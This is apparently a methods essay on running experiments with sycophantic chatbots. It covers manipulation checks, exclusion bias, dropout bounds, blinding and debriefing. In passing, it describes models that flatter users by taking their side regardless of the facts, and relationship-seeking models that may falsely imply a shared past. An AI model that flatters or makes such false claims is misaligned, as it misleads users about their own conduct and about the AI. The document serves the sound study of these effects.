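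Answers to the same question show that one trait can affect how people rate another. Among people whose model had no memory of them, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding version. That is about a quarter of the 50.6-point difference that a real memory made. An experimenter with only these ratings might conclude that the steering vector had given the model a memory.

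Participants may have felt remembered because the relationship-seeking models were friendly, as Kirk and colleagues suggest. Those models may also have written things that implied a shared past, since the trait includes claiming lived experience and showing investment in the user. Researchers can only tell these explanations apart by reading the transcripts. If the models did imply a shared past, they differed from the other models in making a false claim as well as in friendliness.

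In a trial of sycophancy, participants' ratings of a model's warmth, competence and bias may reflect whether it agreed with them as well as how it worded its replies. If participants find the control colder, outside raters can score both models' replies with the verdicts removed, as in the tests before the trial. If the raters find the same gap, the control has a confound that the earlier tests missed. If they find the two models equally warm, the gap probably comes from the agreement and is a result of the trial. Effort is easier to check against behaviour, because the chat software can record how long people take to answer and how much they type.

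### Does asking change the answer?

Psychologists call such questions manipulation checks, which measure whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. Most psychologists regard them as a sign of careful work. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that a check can damage an experiment because the question is itself a new event that can affect the participant.

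Hauser and colleagues give examples of checks that removed an effect, created one or altered it. Sorrow lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if researchers had first asked about their feelings, perhaps because the question led people to attribute their mood to its real cause. In other experiments, the ease of recalling something affected people's judgments only if they had first rated how easy it was. Asking people how angry they were changed how their hearts and blood vessels responded to a provocation. Hauser and colleagues also found 204 articles with a check in five journals. In 88% of them, the check was verbal and its position never varied, so the researchers could not have detected such an influence.

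If participants in a sycophancy trial answer "Did the chatbot take your side?" just before "How right were you?", some will realise that it did and discount what it told them. The measured effect of sycophancy would then be too small.

A check placed after the outcome measure can't affect the outcome, but it is less reliable. People forget what they noticed or infer it from their own answers. Hauser and colleagues give the example of someone who has just punished another person and infers from this that he himself must have been angry. Similarly, a participant who has just rated himself completely in the right may infer that the chatbot agreed with him.

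Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, argue that researchers should always check whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change. If the hypothesis is that a change in x produces a change in y, a test of it means little unless x actually changed. They coded 143 experiments from a year of a leading social psychology journal. Half had a check of some kind, but they rated only nine of the experiments as having a genuine one. Many of the other checks only asked whether participants had read the instructions, or made the desired answer obvious. Hardly any tried to rule out that the treatment had also changed something else. Fiedler and colleagues consider this the mark of the best checks, and a trial of sycophancy needs a check that does it.

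*On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) argues against using manipulation checks except in rare circumstances such as pilot testing, because a check cannot rule out other explanations of an effect and gives researchers unjustified confidence in their findings. A high rating for agreement indeed cannot reveal a confound nobody asked about, but that is a reason to measure more properties. A trial that finds no effect is hard to interpret without knowing whether the models behaved differently.

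It is uncertain how often checks do harm. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments on moral dilemmas, included 58 effects from studies with a check and 51 from studies without one. Effects did not differ significantly by whether a study had a check, or by whether it had a successful one. The comparison is weak because the studies differed in many other ways, and because the most common check compared response times, which doesn't require participants to answer any extra questions. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, a replication study, cites evidence that factual questions can make people more attentive without weakening an effect. However, such questions test people's memory of what they read rather than their impressions of it.

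The disagreement matters less for chatbot trials than for most. Hauser and colleagues and Fiedler and colleagues both recommend checks that participants don't notice, and both accept pilot studies. A transcript is a record that exists anyway, and scoring it afterwards cannot influence anybody. The remaining question is how to collect perceptions, and a reasonable arrangement is:

1. Ask the main outcome questions straight after the conversation.
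2. Then ask about agreement, and after that about warmth, competence, bias and effort.
3. Recruit a separate sample who have the same conversation and rate the chatbot immediately, without answering the outcome questions first.

The separate sample can be small, since about 63 people per arm give 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in perceived agreement. It has to resemble the main sample and take part at around the same time, because people's expectations of chatbots change. Using a separate sample also shortens the main survey. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* (2026) moved its checks to separate samples after finding that a long questionnaire tired participants out.

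If a trial must ask about perceptions before measuring the outcome, it can do so for a random subset of participants and ask the rest afterwards. Suppose sycophancy raises certainty by 5 points when the outcome is measured first and by 2 points when the perception questions come first. Asking about perceptions first has then reduced the effect by 3 points. This difference is an interaction, so estimating it precisely takes many more participants than estimating the effect itself.

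Researchers sometimes run a mediation analysis with the manipulation check as the intermediate variable. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated this analysis in 1,000 experiments of 100 people under each of 72 combinations of conditions. The estimates became unstable when the manipulation was strong and the check measured it accurately, because the arm and the rating are then almost the same variable and a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. If the two correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This analysis therefore works worst when the pair of models is well built. Even stable estimates rest on a correlation between rating and outcome, as in Sun and Wang's analysis of authenticity.

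### People who fail a check

Dropping participants who failed to notice the treatment can seem to sharpen an experiment's result. Hauser and colleagues describe a well-known experiment with a trap question, a long paragraph containing a hidden instruction to ignore the answer choices. More than 30% of people missed the instruction, and only those who caught it responded to the experimental treatment.

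A check that comes after the treatment can bias the results, because the treatment can affect who passes it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres explain this bias in their 2018 article *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment and What to Do about It*. In an invented trial, each arm has 100 people, half of them stubborn, with an average certainty of 60, and half open-minded, with an average of 40. The chatbots have no effect, so both arms average 50.

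The survey then asks what the chatbot said about who was right. Everyone in the sycophantic arm answers correctly. In the control arm, where the chatbot took no side, 25 of the stubborn people remember it as agreeing with them, and the experimenter drops them. The average of those who remain is

(25 × 60 + 50 × 40) / 75 = 46.7.

The estimated effect of sycophancy on certainty is now 3.3 points, although the true effect is zero. Random assignment made the two arms alike, but dropping people removed that similarity. Recruiting more people would not remove the bias.

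Regrouping people according to their answers causes the same problem. Hauser and colleagues recount how the psychologist Stanley Schachter tried to make people anxious to see whether they would want company. When the randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly, he regrouped participants by how anxious they said they were and found a relationship between anxiety and wanting company. That relationship may be real, but anxious people may also differ from calm ones in other ways that make them want company.

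The remedy is to screen for attention before assignment and then keep everyone in their randomly assigned arm. Kirk and colleagues removed people who failed attention or engagement checks before randomising the rest. Early screening has two problems, though neither makes the arms unequal. People who have just passed a trap question tend to read what follows more suspiciously. The checks are also imperfect. In a survey with four such questions, passing one correlated with passing another at only 0.38 to 0.46.

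When researchers have already dropped participants, readers can estimate how much this could have changed the result. Cheng and colleagues removed 32 of the 832 people in their live-chat experiment for failing an attention check. The arms differed by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale of how right people felt. Including the 32 people could have changed that difference by less than half a point, even if all of them had given the most extreme answers.

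### People who leave

Participants who quit drop out of the sample, and more may quit when the chatbot withholds agreement. Suppose 100 people start in each arm and report in a survey whether they think they were in the right.

| | Sycophantic arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 100 | 100 |
| Finished | 98 | 84 |
| Said yes | 59 | 42 |
| Possible number of yes answers among all 100 | 59 to 61 | 42 to 58 |

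Among those who finished, 60% said yes in one arm and 50% in the control arm, a difference of 10 percentage points. But the 16 people who left the control arm might all have said yes or all have said no. The difference could therefore be as small as 59 − 58 = 1 point or as large as 61 − 42 = 19 points. These worst-case bounds don't depend on why people left. They also don't include sampling error, which would widen the range by more than 10 points at each end with groups of this size.

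The invented dropout rates resemble those in the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of people who saw random sets of numbers, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sets that confirmed their guesses. The researchers had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but because completion differed between arms, they used a language model to recover partial answers from the conversations where possible.

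Their main finding about confidence survives the worst case. Among people who gave a final rating, confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random arm. A change in confidence can't exceed 100 points in either direction, so if everyone who left had gained 100, the average for the whole arm would be

0.839 × (−56.8) + 0.161 × 100 = −31.6.

In the confirming arm, where hardly any ratings were missing, the average change lies between +7.5 and +11.1. The two arms therefore differed by at least 39 points, whatever the missing ratings would have been. With the same dropout, an effect of 3 or 4 points, which is more typical of sycophancy trials, could not be distinguished from no effect.

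Preventing dropout is better than bounding its effect. It helps to ask the main outcome question immediately after the last reply, and to pay people who stop chatting early to answer it. An experimenter can also offer a larger payment to a random sample of those who left, since even a few answers narrow the bounds considerably. Kirk and colleagues paid bonuses for completed weeks and allowed one missed session a week. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one session in their four-week trial, 91.2% reached the end, and dropout did not differ between arms. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a cold model might drive away people who want comfort while a gushing one drives away those who dislike flattery.

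### Expectations and blinding

In a drug trial, people who take a dummy pill don't know it, so both groups expect the same benefit, but participants in a chatbot trial can read what the chatbot writes, so their expectations may differ between groups. Boot, Simons and colleagues argued in their 2013 article *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* that giving the control group something to do is not enough, because the two activities may raise different expectations. For instance, people who watched a clip of an action game expected it to help with tests of vision and attention more than people who watched a slower game did. These expectations matched the pattern of results in studies of training with such games.

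Participants probably also expect different things from different chatbots. In the experiment by Hall and Hart, people felt they had learned more from a chatbot that challenged them. They may have learned more, or they may have said so because they believe criticism is good for them. To investigate this, an experimenter can show sample conversations to a separate group and ask which chatbot would make a person more certain, more satisfied or better informed. If the group's predictions match the trial's results on learning but not on certainty, expectation is a plausible explanation for the learning result but a poor one for the certainty result.

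Blinding (keeping people from knowing which arm someone is in) is still partly possible. Both models should have the same name, interface, introduction and typing speed. The consent form can say that chatbots in the study vary in how they respond and may be wrong, without mentioning agreement. Nobody who answers participants' questions, scores transcripts or decides what data to exclude should know which arm is which, so the data files should label the arms A and B until the analysis is final.

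At the end of the study, the experimenter can ask participants what they think it was about and whether they think the chatbot had special instructions. People who guess correctly should stay in the analysis, for the same reason as those who fail an attention check. If 30% of the sycophantic arm and 5% of the control arm guess that the study was about flattery, the experimenter should report the difference and consider whether people who suspect flattery would discount it or play along.

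### Telling participants afterwards

Some participants will leave the conversation too certain that they treated somebody well, and they may act on that belief. Cheng and colleagues chose minor disputes and told participants in the debriefing whether they had talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing model.

That is necessary, but it may not undo the effect. People can keep a belief after learning that its source was unreliable, particularly if they have since thought of their own reasons for it. Jurafsky's remark suggests that people who already know chatbots flatter may also need to hear that the flattery changes how they see a quarrel. The man who cancelled dinner could be told, "This chatbot had instructions to take your side whatever you told it. It would have taken your sister's side if she had written to it." The debriefing could then invite him to write down how the evening looked to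 her.

An experimenter can test whether the debriefing works by asking participants again who was right, once after the debriefing and once a week later. If certainty remains higher in the sycophantic arm, the debriefing needs to be stronger, and the experimenter has also learned something about how long the effect lasts. People from a challenging arm need the same care, since a chatbot may have told them that they behaved unacceptably when they had not.

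Longer trials should check for harm throughout the study, not just at the end. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm in every conversation, educational material every week, and a full explanation with advice on relationships with AI when the study finished. They also found that sadness about the conversations ending rose in the last week, so participants may need warning before they lose a chatbot they have talked to for a month.

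Participants who quit halfway are the easiest to miss, because the debriefing usually comes after the last question. The model may have given them several rounds of unwarranted approval before they quit, so the experimenter should send them the debriefing through the recruitment platform. If anyone's transcript mentions self-harm or stopping a medicine, the experimenter should contact that person without waiting for the study to end.
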